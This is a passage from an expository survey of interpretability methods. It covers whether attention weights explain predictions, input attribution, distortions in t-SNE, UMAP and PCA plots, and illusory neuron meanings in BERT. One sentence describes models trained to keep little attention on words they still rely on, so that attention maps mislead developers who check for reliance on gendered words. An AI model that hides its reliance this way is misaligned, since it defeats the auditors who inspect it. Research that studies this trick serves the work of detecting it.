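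Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. Their results do not count against attention as a plausible account, but they say the adversaries are a reason for caution if one wants the one faithful account. Jacovi and Goldberg think the search for counterexamples is unproductive, because any explanation simplifies and critics will always find inputs on which it fails. They think it would be more useful to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

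### Removing the most heavily weighted parts

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether removing a heavily weighted position affects the output more than removing a lightly weighted one. This is a weaker requirement, and it relies on neither of Jain and Wallace's premises. In trained classifiers for topics and review ratings, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and reran the output layer.

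Removing the position with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but the effect was often tiny. In models that put their final attention on whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per document, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of documents. This may be partly because documents repeat information. For example, a question about sports can mention sports in several sentences.

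Serrano and Smith then removed positions one at a time until the model's decision changed. If attention weights rank importance well, removing the positions with the largest weights first should change the decision after few removals. This order took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking positions by gradient generally took fewer still. In every model with an encoder, the number of documents on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number on which the attention ranking did. In some recurrent models, the decision didn't change until almost every position had been removed.

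These experiments also support the account of mixing. Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder used only two neighbours on each side of a word, and sooner still without an encoder. In the models without one, ranking positions by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better. So the weights can be a good guide to importance when each vector represents only one word.

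### Input attribution as an alternative

Input attribution methods, also called saliency methods, estimate how much each input word contributed to an output. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that a developer who wants to know which words mattered should use one of these methods instead of attention. They reason that researchers who judge attention by how well it matches gradients might as well use the gradients.

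One way to compute such scores is to multiply the gradient at a word by the word's embedding, which takes only one extra backward pass through the model. Another is to erase the word and measure the change in output. A third is to pass the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer. All three methods account for everything between the input and the output, while attention weights describe one step in the middle.

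Bastings and Filippova also describe work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little attention weight on certain words while still relying on them. For example, the attention map of such a model could mislead a developer who is checking whether it relies on gendered words.

Input attribution also has problems. Erasing a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the output. Some methods give unintuitive results, and a list of scores cannot show how words such as "not" and "good" work in combination. Bastings and Filippova accept these limits and endorse no particular method.

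Some researchers question whether text classification was the right test. Translation models get much worse when their attention weights are all made equal, but many classifiers do not. The survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) cites work that found attention weights consistent with importance measures and human judgments on tasks that involve two texts, but not on tasks that involve one.

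### Tests on models that generate text

The classifiers in the 2019 dispute had one or two attention layers. A modern language model has many attention heads, so researchers also have to decide which ones to look at.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) compared the last layer's attention weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with input attribution scores and random scores. In one test, they kept each word with a probability that rose with its score, blanked the rest and measured how much of the original output survived. Attention averaged 0.493 in one model and 0.461 in the other, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores and 0.505 and 0.467 for the best methods. When they removed the high-scoring words, attention did no better than chance overall (0.768 and 0.507, against 0.779 and 0.499 for random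 scores). The last layer's attention therefore helps somewhat to find words that are enough to preserve an output, but does little to find all the words that matter.

The strongest recent defence of attention uses every head but does not trust them equally. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from the fact that heads do different jobs. They asked Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head put high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the answer, while two others put them on seemingly unrelated words. Their method, AT2, gives each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores a piece of the input $s$ by

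$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\,\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the weight that the head gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid random parts of the input in 2,000 examples, 32 times each, and recorded how the probability of the answer changed. After this they could score new inputs from the attention weights alone.

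AT2 predicted the effects of hiding text about as well as methods that run many hiding experiments on every new input, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average over all heads did badly. Attention weights evidently do contain information about influence, but finding out which heads are informative requires running experiments first. An ordinary attention map doesn't include the coefficients those experiments provide. AT2 also beat gradients, although the comparison used only the size of the gradient. Bastings and Filippova would call that a measure of sensitivity, which they distinguish from a word's actual contribution.

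AT2 predicts the effect of removing words, not of shifting attention while keeping the words, which is closer to Jain and Wallace's exclusivity test. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, shifted attention in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama models by adding a constant to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all heads and layers, before softmax. The largest constant raised average attention to these tokens by 16% in OPT and 24% in the smaller Llama model. They report no significant benefit in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama, and harm in the larger Llama, though from only two runs. In OPT, small gains at short distances and small losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out.

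Dangal and Shakya's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that attention mostly describes a model's behavior rather than determining it. They confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions back, but many of the null results concern tokens 40 to 90 positions back. They also report the outcome as a change in "degradation", but their only formula for degradation measures how attention falls with distance, so it is unclear whether they measured the models' predictions at all.

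A second experiment did measure behaviour. Dangal and Shakya gave the models four invented facts and checked whether the right name outranked the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and the smaller Llama in 58.5%. They present this as evidence that loss of attention does not predict retrieval. But attention falls off more slowly with distance in OPT than in Llama, so one would expect OPT to do better based on attention. Both models improved with distance while attention fell, which is better evidence for their view, but the facts were also further apart in the longer-distance trials.

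*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of text inserted into a model's context, using 36 matched cases. The only kind that affected the model's behaviour ranked third in attention, and the kind that received the most attention had no effect. The attention measurements were averaged over all heads in one layer, which could have hidden a single important head.

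Other evidence suggests that attention matters. In *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), a prompt gave Google's Gemma a false answer to a factual question, and the model copied it. The researchers then added a vector to the model's internal state at the position of the false answer. This disrupted later attention to that position, and Gemma switched to the true answer it had memorised. The same vector had little effect on attention at other positions. But it also changed the content stored at the false answer, so attention may not have been the only cause of the switch.

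A researcher can separate the two by blocking attention directly. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses nearly the same operation as Serrano and Smith to find which steps of a model's written reasoning affect what it writes next. It sets the weights on one step to zero in every head of a layer and rescales the others. The calculation is approximate because later steps may already contain information from the blocked one. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) proposes a way to build known relations between concepts into attention. Because of the dispute, every time it measures a change in attention, it also checks whether the output changed.

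### Whether the maps help people

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person reading it. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, divided 180 people into nine groups and showed them an image classifier's predictions about birds. Eight of the groups also saw explanations, each group from a different method. Everyone then judged when the classifier would be right or wrong. People who saw heatmaps did not do significantly better than people who saw no explanation. Two other methods did help, one that named the concepts behind a prediction and one that showed how the image would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer.

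The title is misleading, because the study's "attention" maps came from input attribution methods for images, not from attention weights, and the study did not test a language model. Bastings and Filippova recommend one of these types of method for text, so if the result carries over to language, it is a problem for their alternative as much as for attention.

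## What a two-dimensional plot of embeddings preserves

An embedding plot shows a model's vectors rather than its attention weights, so the dispute over attention doesn't apply to it. But a plot of BERT's vectors in two dimensions has to distort some of the distances between them. At most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance from one another, whereas the 768-dimensional space of BERT's vectors allows 769. The algorithms t-SNE, UMAP and PCA distort different distances.

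### How t-SNE places the dots

t-SNE turns distances into probabilities, once for the original vectors and once for the dots, and moves the dots until the two sets of probabilities agree as closely as possible. For the original vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the probability that point $i$ picks point $j$ as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

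where $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. Suppose a point has only two others around it, at distances 1 and 3, and $\sigma_i = 1$. The exponentials are 0.607 and 0.011, so the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018.

Users choose a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm adjusts $\sigma_i$ for each point until it reaches that perplexity. A point that divides its probability equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30. The point in the example has a perplexity of 1.09 because nearly all its probability goes to one neighbour. This adjustment makes $\sigma_i$ small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, so a tight cluster and a loose one can look equally dense in the plot.

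t-SNE then combines the two directions into one number per pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$. For the dots $y_1, \dots, y_n$ it uses a different formula, and it looks for the positions that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two sets of probabilities differ:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

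Each term is weighted by $p_{ij}$, so the penalty is largest when true neighbours are drawn far apart. Pairs that were originally far apart have a tiny $p_{ij}$, so their exact distance hardly matters.

The formula for the dots falls more slowly with distance than the one for the vectors, so the plot stretches the gaps. In the example, the far point is three times as distant as the near one, and the near point is about 55 times as probable. To match that ratio, a plot that draws the near pair 1 unit apart must draw the far pair about 10.4 units apart.

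### How UMAP and PCA differ

UMAP links each vector to its nearest neighbours, then positions the dots by making linked ones attract each other while all of them repel. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that UMAP produces more compact clusters than t-SNE because its attraction is stronger. *Reviewer #2* (2025) also attributes the main difference between the two methods to how UMAP positions the dots, not how it models neighbours.

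PCA projects each vector onto the two directions of greatest variation, without considering which vectors are neighbours. Distant dots therefore always represent distant vectors, but nearby dots may represent distant vectors too. This helps explain why the uses of "strike" in *LayerFlow* formed three clusters with UMAP and none with PCA. UMAP pulls neighbours together, whereas PCA can show a group only if it is separate from the others along those two directions.

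### The impostor datasets

A t-SNE plot with clear clusters does not reveal how strongly the original vectors cluster, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. Their proof rests on what happens when a constant $C$ is added to every squared distance. Take two clusters whose members are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters, and let $C$ be 1,000. The squares 1 and 9 become 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances become about 31.64 and 31.76. Points in the other cluster used to be three times as far away as points in the same one, and are now only 0.4% further. But in the neighbour probabilities, with $d_{ij}$ for the distance between two points, the constant cancels:

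$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\; e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2} \sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

This holds for every value of $\sigma_i$, so the search for the $\sigma_i$ that gives the chosen perplexity ends at the same value as before. All the probabilities are therefore the same, and t-SNE can produce the same set of plots for both datasets.

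Vectors with the new distances always exist. One way to build them is to give each point its own extra coordinate, equal to $\sqrt{500}$ for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds 500 + 500 = 1000 to their squared distance.

Bergam and colleagues measure clustering with the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. In the example, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.004, and a larger constant would bring it arbitrarily close to 0. Bergam and colleagues call the weakly clustered version an impostor dataset. They built one from measurements of 2,638 single cells, and its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's. Researchers often run PCA before t-SNE, which breaks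 the exact equality, but datasets with very different degrees of clustering still gave similar plots.

t-SNE produces the same plot if the same constant is added to every squared distance between vectors. Adding the constant does not change the order of each point's neighbours, so the plot can still be right about which vectors are closest. Ignoring the constant can even be useful, because independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE filters it out. But the plot cannot show whether the difference between two groups accounts for most of the distance between their vectors or almost none of it. Clean clusters for a word with several meanings would be compatible with either.

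### Small changes, inserted points and outliers

The same argument implies that almost identical datasets can give entirely different plots. Shrinking a dataset and adding a constant can make all its distances nearly equal without changing its plot, so nearly equidistant datasets can produce every plot that t-SNE can. Bergam and colleagues started from 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by about 1% or less, and obtained very different plots. They designed the changes to have this effect, and ordinary noise may not have it. But distances in high-dimensional data tend to be similar, so the weakness extends beyond artificial cases.

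A single extra point can also distort a plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE displayed correctly, and then added one point at their mean. The clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot but remained in the PCA plot. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, a typical point is about 45 units from the centre and 63 from any other point. The added point was therefore the nearest neighbour of most of the data, and t-SNE's objective favoured keeping all the points close to it. UMAP was less sensitive to one added point, although several could change its clusters substantially.

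They repeated the test on 2,225 BBC news articles embedded with RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT. Adding 220 points designed to connect the topics halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. Adding about 1,100 distant outliers left the topic clusters intact, because t-SNE placed the outliers among the other points.

That second result is also a failure, because a reader would not have noticed that a third of the points were far from the rest. The normalisation gives every point neighbours, however distant, and t-SNE then draws the point close to some of them. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a large plot, whatever the data, the gap between one dot and the rest cannot exceed about 3.27 times the width of the rest. In practice, the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent transactions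 with the others, while PCA mostly kept them separate.

### When the clusters are real

Other theorems favour t-SNE. Bergam and colleagues cite proofs by Linderman and Steinerberger and by Arora and colleagues that if the original data form round, well-separated clusters, the plot will show them. These proofs don't establish that clusters seen in a plot are well separated in the data, which is what someone reading the plot needs to know. The two results are consistent because t-SNE can show strong clusters and also make weak ones look just as strong.

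A plot can also show overlapping groups as separate clusters. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) drew 500 points from two overlapping two-dimensional clouds. t-SNE did not have to reduce the number of dimensions, but it still pushed points from the overlap towards the edge of one cluster or the other. With a perplexity of 5 instead of 50, it also broke the clouds into small fragments. The cause is that an input's best position in the plot can jump as the input moves gradually from one cloud's centre to the other's. Liu and colleagues found the same effect in image data, where images with ambiguous classifier predictions landed in well-separated clusters. If word vectors behave in the same way, a use of a word that falls between two meanings would appear in the plot as a clear example of one of them.

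Liu and colleagues propose two scores for finding such distortions. One measures how far a point moves when its input changes moderately, which helps identify points whose cluster membership t-SNE overstates. The other measures sensitivity to tiny changes and helps users avoid a perplexity so small that it creates fragments.

### Different runs and stable noise

t-SNE and UMAP usually begin from a starting layout and improve it step by step, so two runs on the same data can end in different places. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. On some datasets the plots barely changed. On others they changed a great deal, and for one dataset of circles in three dimensions, even the number of apparent clusters depended on the run.

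Agreement between repeated runs of the algorithm does not show that a pattern is real. Nylund and colleagues also sampled points from a single three-dimensional bell-shaped distribution, which has no clusters. UMAP produced almost the same plot every time, with dense and sparse patches that were not in the underlying distribution. The plots agreed because every run used the same random sample and reproduced its chance irregularities.

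To expose false patterns in the plots, researchers added random noise to the data before each run, lined up the resulting plots and took the median position of each dot. Noise of 1% to 5% reduced the false structure with little loss on standard quality measures. More noise made local neighbourhoods less accurate, though some measures of the overall layout improved.

### How researchers read the plots

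Scientists often interpret features of a plot that the dimensionality reduction algorithm does not preserve. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The most common use of the plots, in 65% of the papers, was to compare several clusters. Some researchers interpreted distances between clusters in plots that do not preserve them, or interpreted the axes of t-SNE and UMAP plots, although those axes have no meaning. Many papers used a plot to confirm an existing belief. If the expected groups looked separate, the researchers took this as evidence that the groups were distinguishable in the data. The survey does not count how often each mistake occurred, and 71 papers are a small sample of the tens of thousands that matched its search.

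*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 papers and found that, even in a field that specialises in visualisation, 44% gave no reason for their choice of algorithm. Jeon and colleagues used earlier experiments and user studies to work out which algorithms suit which questions. The alternatives to t-SNE and UMAP are PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS). MDS tries to preserve all pairwise distances.

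| Question about the data | Better choice, according to Jeon and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Which points are neighbours? | t-SNE or UMAP |
| Which points form a cluster? | t-SNE or UMAP |
| Which points are outliers? | t-SNE or UMAP |
| How far apart are two points or clusters? | PCA or MDS |
| How well do labelled classes separate? | PCA or MDS |
| How dense is a cluster? | PCA or MDS |

The row on outliers conflicts with what Bergam and colleagues found. Jeon and colleagues rely partly on a user study in which people identified outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP. That is good evidence for the datasets in the study, but the proof and the fraud example show that these methods can place a point very far from everything else among ordinary points. The row on labelled classes matters most for language models, because researchers often colour the dots by grammatical category or word sense and look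 for separation, which t-SNE and UMAP tend to exaggerate.

### The case for plotting anyway

de Bodt and colleagues, whose 21 authors include one of UMAP's inventors, accept that the plots distort data but defend them as tools for exploration. They compare a plot to a microscope: it can reveal something that nobody thought to look for, which the researcher then tests by other means. In their own work, plots have exposed clusters of retracted papers, duplicated samples and wrong labels. A published plot also lets readers examine data that they would probably never download. And clustering algorithms, which attract less criticism, can distort data even more, because they force every point into a separate group.

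In one example, a language model computed vectors for 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia. UMAP and t-SNE plots of these vectors both showed clusters for recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics, and t-SNE also separated smaller ones, such as individual countries. PCA and MDS produced blurs. MDS failed because the distances between paragraphs were all similar, which left little structure to reproduce. On this and three biological datasets, t-SNE preserved more nearest neighbours than the other methods, while PCA and MDS best preserved the overall pattern of distances.

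The Wikipedia picture is good evidence that a plot can help someone browse a large collection. It is weaker evidence that the topics form separate groups in the original space, because the colours mark clusters that an algorithm found in the UMAP plot itself. De Bodt and colleagues warn against using those clusters for further analysis.

Their advice follows from treating plots as a source of hypotheses:

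- Draw the data with several algorithms and settings, and report which ones were tried.
- State how much of the variance a PCA plot shows, or what share of nearest neighbours a t-SNE or UMAP plot keeps.
- Leave out axis marks where distances have no meaning.
- Run any clustering, classification or statistical test on higher-dimensional data, not on the two plotted coordinates.
- Test every pattern independently before making a claim about it.

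The word-sense test by Coenen and colleagues, which used the full BERT vectors, is an example of the last two.

*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) presents another check, which can explain why expected clusters are missing from a t-SNE or UMAP plot. It examines the network of neighbours that these methods build before they place any points. For each point, it calculates precision, the share of the point's total link strength that goes to points with the same label, and recall, the share of all points with that label that it links to. For example, a point with 15 equally strong links, 12 of them to its own class, has a precision of 0.8. If links between classes dominate the network, no layout based on it will separate the classes, so the cause must be the data or the number of neighbours. If the network separates the classes but the plot doesn't, the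 layout is at fault.

### Dominant dimensions in language models

Language-model vectors have a further peculiarity, which affects the distances before anyone draws a plot. Researchers usually compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

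One large value can largely determine the cosine similarity between two vectors. The vectors (30, 1, −1) and (30, −1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.996, although they are exact opposites in two of their three dimensions. Without the first dimension, the similarity would be −1.

Ethayarajh (2019) reported in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that the vectors in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo occupy a narrow cone. In the last layer of GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity close to 1. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced much of this to a few "rogue" dimensions, often only one to three, which were frequently not the ones that mattered most to the model's behaviour. Standardising each dimension, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, largely removed the problem. The narrow cone is therefore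 partly a result of how similarity is measured, and a high cosine similarity does not prove that a model treats two words as alike.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that later models, including Llama 2, also have a few values thousands of times larger than typical ones. These values occur in a few fixed dimensions, mainly at the first token and other attention sinks, and barely change with the input. They could badly distort a plot that includes those positions, but restricting the plot to ordinary words may avoid the problem.

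The first two principal components of the Wikipedia vectors held only 6.6% of the variance, so no single dimension can have dominated the variation between paragraphs. But PCA subtracts the average vector first, so this figure could not reveal a large offset shared by all the paragraphs. Such an offset does not affect t-SNE with Euclidean distances either, but it affects any plot or comparison based on cosine similarity. Comparing the average cosine similarity of random pairs of vectors before and after standardising would show whether a given model and layer have this problem.

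### What PCA can hide

Unlike t-SNE and UMAP, PCA gives the same result on every run and does not pull overlapping groups apart. But it ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, which may not match how much the model uses them.

Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first reflects the length of the text and has a variance of 100. The second is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and has a variance of 1. A PCA plot with a single axis would show 99% of the variance by keeping the first number and discarding the second. If the next layer ignores length and multiplies the second number by 20 to choose between "is" and "are", the plot omits the only number that the layer uses.

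Such omissions are likely when two axes represent hundreds of dimensions. In the Wikipedia example, a PCA plot leaves out more than 93% of the variance. Even a direction with fairly high variance can be missing. In human genetic data that de Bodt and colleagues plotted, one group overlapped with others on the first two components but separated from them on the third. Plotting a few more components would reveal that separation, but not a direction that ranks five-hundredth in variance.

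The choice of inputs also affects how PCA ranks directions. Sentences that differ mainly in whether they are true may separate on the first component, but in ordinary text the same difference could be too small to appear in the plot. Overlap between groups in a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence that a model does not represent the property that distinguishes them. Researchers need labels to find a low-variance direction, as when they train a probe. To find out whether the model uses that direction, they have to change the vector along it and observe the output.

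## How a neuron's apparent meaning changes with the dataset

Researchers can examine one dimension at a time instead of plotting hundreds at once. Each of the 768 positions in a BERT vector is called a neuron, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation. To name a neuron, a researcher runs a large collection of sentences through the model and reads the ten or so with the highest activations. If most of them are about cooking, the researcher might call it a cooking neuron.

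The same method works for any direction in the embedding space. The activation of a sentence vector $x$ along a direction $v$ is the dot product $x \cdot v$. For the vector (3, 1), the first neuron's activation is 3, and the activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6.

A list of a neuron's top examples draws on far more text than an attention map of one sentence, but it contains only the most extreme cases, all from one dataset.

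### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, applied this method to the last layer of the smaller version of BERT. They represented each sentence by the vector of BERT's special opening token. Among questions from the website Quora, the top examples for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The neuron seemed to detect song titles, or perhaps questions worded that way.

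They then ran the same model on other texts. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for neuron 221 began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each of the three lists suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but the meanings are unrelated.

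### Neurons and random directions

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 from Quora, 58,645 from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, 203,736 from Wikipedia at large and 198,085 from novels. Annotators read sets of ten sentences, which were either the top examples for a randomly chosen neuron, the top examples for a random direction, or random sentences. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples. Two annotators looked for patterns in each set, and a pattern could be any property that at least three sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

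| Type of set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Average number of sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The random sentences show that the corpora are varied enough that ten sentences don't usually share a theme by chance. But the random directions are the decisive control. A random direction mixes all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions, so there is no reason to expect training to have given it a meaning. If its top examples look as meaningful as a neuron's, then the neuron's examples are not evidence that it stands for a concept. Without this control, the contrast between 80% and 14% would have looked like strong evidence that most of BERT's neurons stand for concepts.

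The samples are small, so these results are compatible with a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions. The results also do not rule out that neurons carry information. A random direction still lies in the space of BERT's own vectors, so the patterns along it reflect how BERT arranges sentences there.

Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, but it is unclear how many neurons this average covers. If annotators had read the top examples for all 25 neurons in all four corpora, the paper's table would account for 100 sets of examples for neurons, but it accounts for only 25.

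Annotator error also contributes to the illusion. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the sets of random sentences, and only one did in another 38%, so a single annotator would have found a pattern in about a third of them on average. Anyone who names neurons while working alone, without random sentences for comparison, could easily make the same mistake.

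### Why almost any direction seems to have a meaning

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and a collection of questions forms three clusters: songs at (3, 10), recipes at (1, 11) and mathematics at (2, 8). Sorting from highest to lowest by the first number puts songs first, and sorting by the second puts recipes first. An arbitrary direction such as (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first, gives scores of −7 for songs, −10 for recipes and −6 for mathematics, so mathematics comes first. Some cluster always lies furthest along any direction, so almost any direction seems to have a meaning.

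Now suppose an encyclopaedia occupies another part of the space, with dated events at (3, 2), census figures at (1, 3) and biology at (2, 0). Sorting by the first number puts dated events at the top. The first neuron's meaning appears to have changed, although the model is the same.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept:

- **Global concepts** become steadily more common along a direction, wherever one starts. Mathematics would be a global concept for the first neuron if the share of sentences about it rose with the first number in both the questions and the encyclopaedia.
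- **Dataset-level concepts** follow a direction only in the region that one dataset occupies. Mathematics would be one if its share rose among the questions but not in the encyclopaedia.
- **Local concepts** form clusters but have no direction along which they become more common. The songs in the example are a local concept. They are at the top only because no other cluster of questions lies further out.

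A list of top examples can make a local concept look global, and it can also hide global concepts. If a direction combines ten global concepts, its top ten sentences might include one about each, and a reader would see no pattern.

A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its full vector with high accuracy, which is strong evidence that the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's embedding space. The evidence that the patterns come from local clusters is weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar the top sentences were to one another, and how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the full space. If the top sentences come from one cluster, the two sets of similarities should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. The difference was statistically significant,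 but both figures are so low that clusters may explain only part of the effect.

Top examples also tend to be unusual sentences. One Quora question about slang in a Dr. Dre song was among the top ten for 56 neurons. The 1% of questions furthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or 10%, so outliers are not the main cause.

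### Trends that hold in every corpus

To look for global concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues used all the sentences instead of the top ten. For each neuron, they divided a corpus into five equal groups, from lowest to highest activation, and counted how often each of 915 common words or word pieces occurred in each group. A word trends steadily if its count consistently rises or consistently falls from one group to the next. Five groups can be ranked in 120 ways, and two of these are steady, so the probability of a steady trend by chance is 1.7%.

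| Corpora in which the trend had to be steady | Share of neuron–word pairs |
|---|---|
| One | 23–30% |
| Two | 7–11% |
| Three | 3–4% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Most trends therefore do not hold in all four corpora. The final 1.9% is still far above the chance rate for all four, which would be less than one in ten million. The 1.7% chance rate is for a single corpus.

A stricter comparison assumes that the trends in each corpus are real but unrelated to those in the others. In each of the four corpora, 11% to 15% of pairs had a rising trend. Multiplying the four shares, we would expect 0.03% of pairs to rise in all four, but 0.8% did, about 25 times as many. Another 0.8% fell in all four. So BERT does seem to have some global directions.

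These directions mostly concern common words, though, rather than topics such as song titles. The quotation mark (125 neurons), "can" (120) and "is" (99) were among the tokens with steady trends for the most neurons. Some of the trends may reflect sentence length, since longer sentences contain more of most common words.

### Persuasive examples and untested claims

A year before the BERT study, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers relied too much on attractive pictures and selected examples. A vivid picture can make people feel they understand a model whether or not the picture is faithful, so they may not think to test it. Researchers who judge pictures by eye may also pick the most striking ones, even unintentionally, or see what they expect to see.

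Leavitt and Morcos list three assumptions that top examples encourage: that the examples represent the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of what the network does, and that the neuron is typical of the network. The first does not hold for neuron 221. The evidence on the second is mixed. One group ablated a well-known "sentiment neuron" in an older language model and found that the model could still detect sentiment almost as well. Another found that ablating neurons selective for linguistic properties did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

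Their remedy is to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" is weak, because some selective neurons might exist by chance. A stronger hypothesis about an image model is that ablating neurons selective for curves will reduce its accuracy on round objects, and that ablating the most selective ones will reduce it most. A competing hypothesis is that removing a direction spread across many neurons will reduce accuracy more.

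The usual defence of pictures and examples is that researchers need a source of hypotheses, as de Bodt and colleagues argue for embedding plots. Leavitt and Morcos agree, calling intuition "an indispensable first step", but they object to stopping there. In the BERT study, the Quora examples suggested a reasonable hypothesis about neuron 221, but repeating the search on Wikipedia was enough to refute it.

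### Features found by sparse autoencoders

One response to the BERT study is that individual neurons are the wrong units to name. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to split a model's vectors into parts with one meaning each. It approximates each vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

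where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_j$ is a learned direction and $z_j$ is its activation. Researchers call each such unit a feature. There are many more features than dimensions, but training pushes nearly all the activations to zero for any one token. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features for a small Gemma 2 model, with an average of 80 to 320 active at a time.

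There are too many features for people to read the top examples of each, so researchers have language models describe them. This approach began with neurons in 2023, when Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe those in GPT-2. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the descriptions closely matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons but failed for the vast majority.

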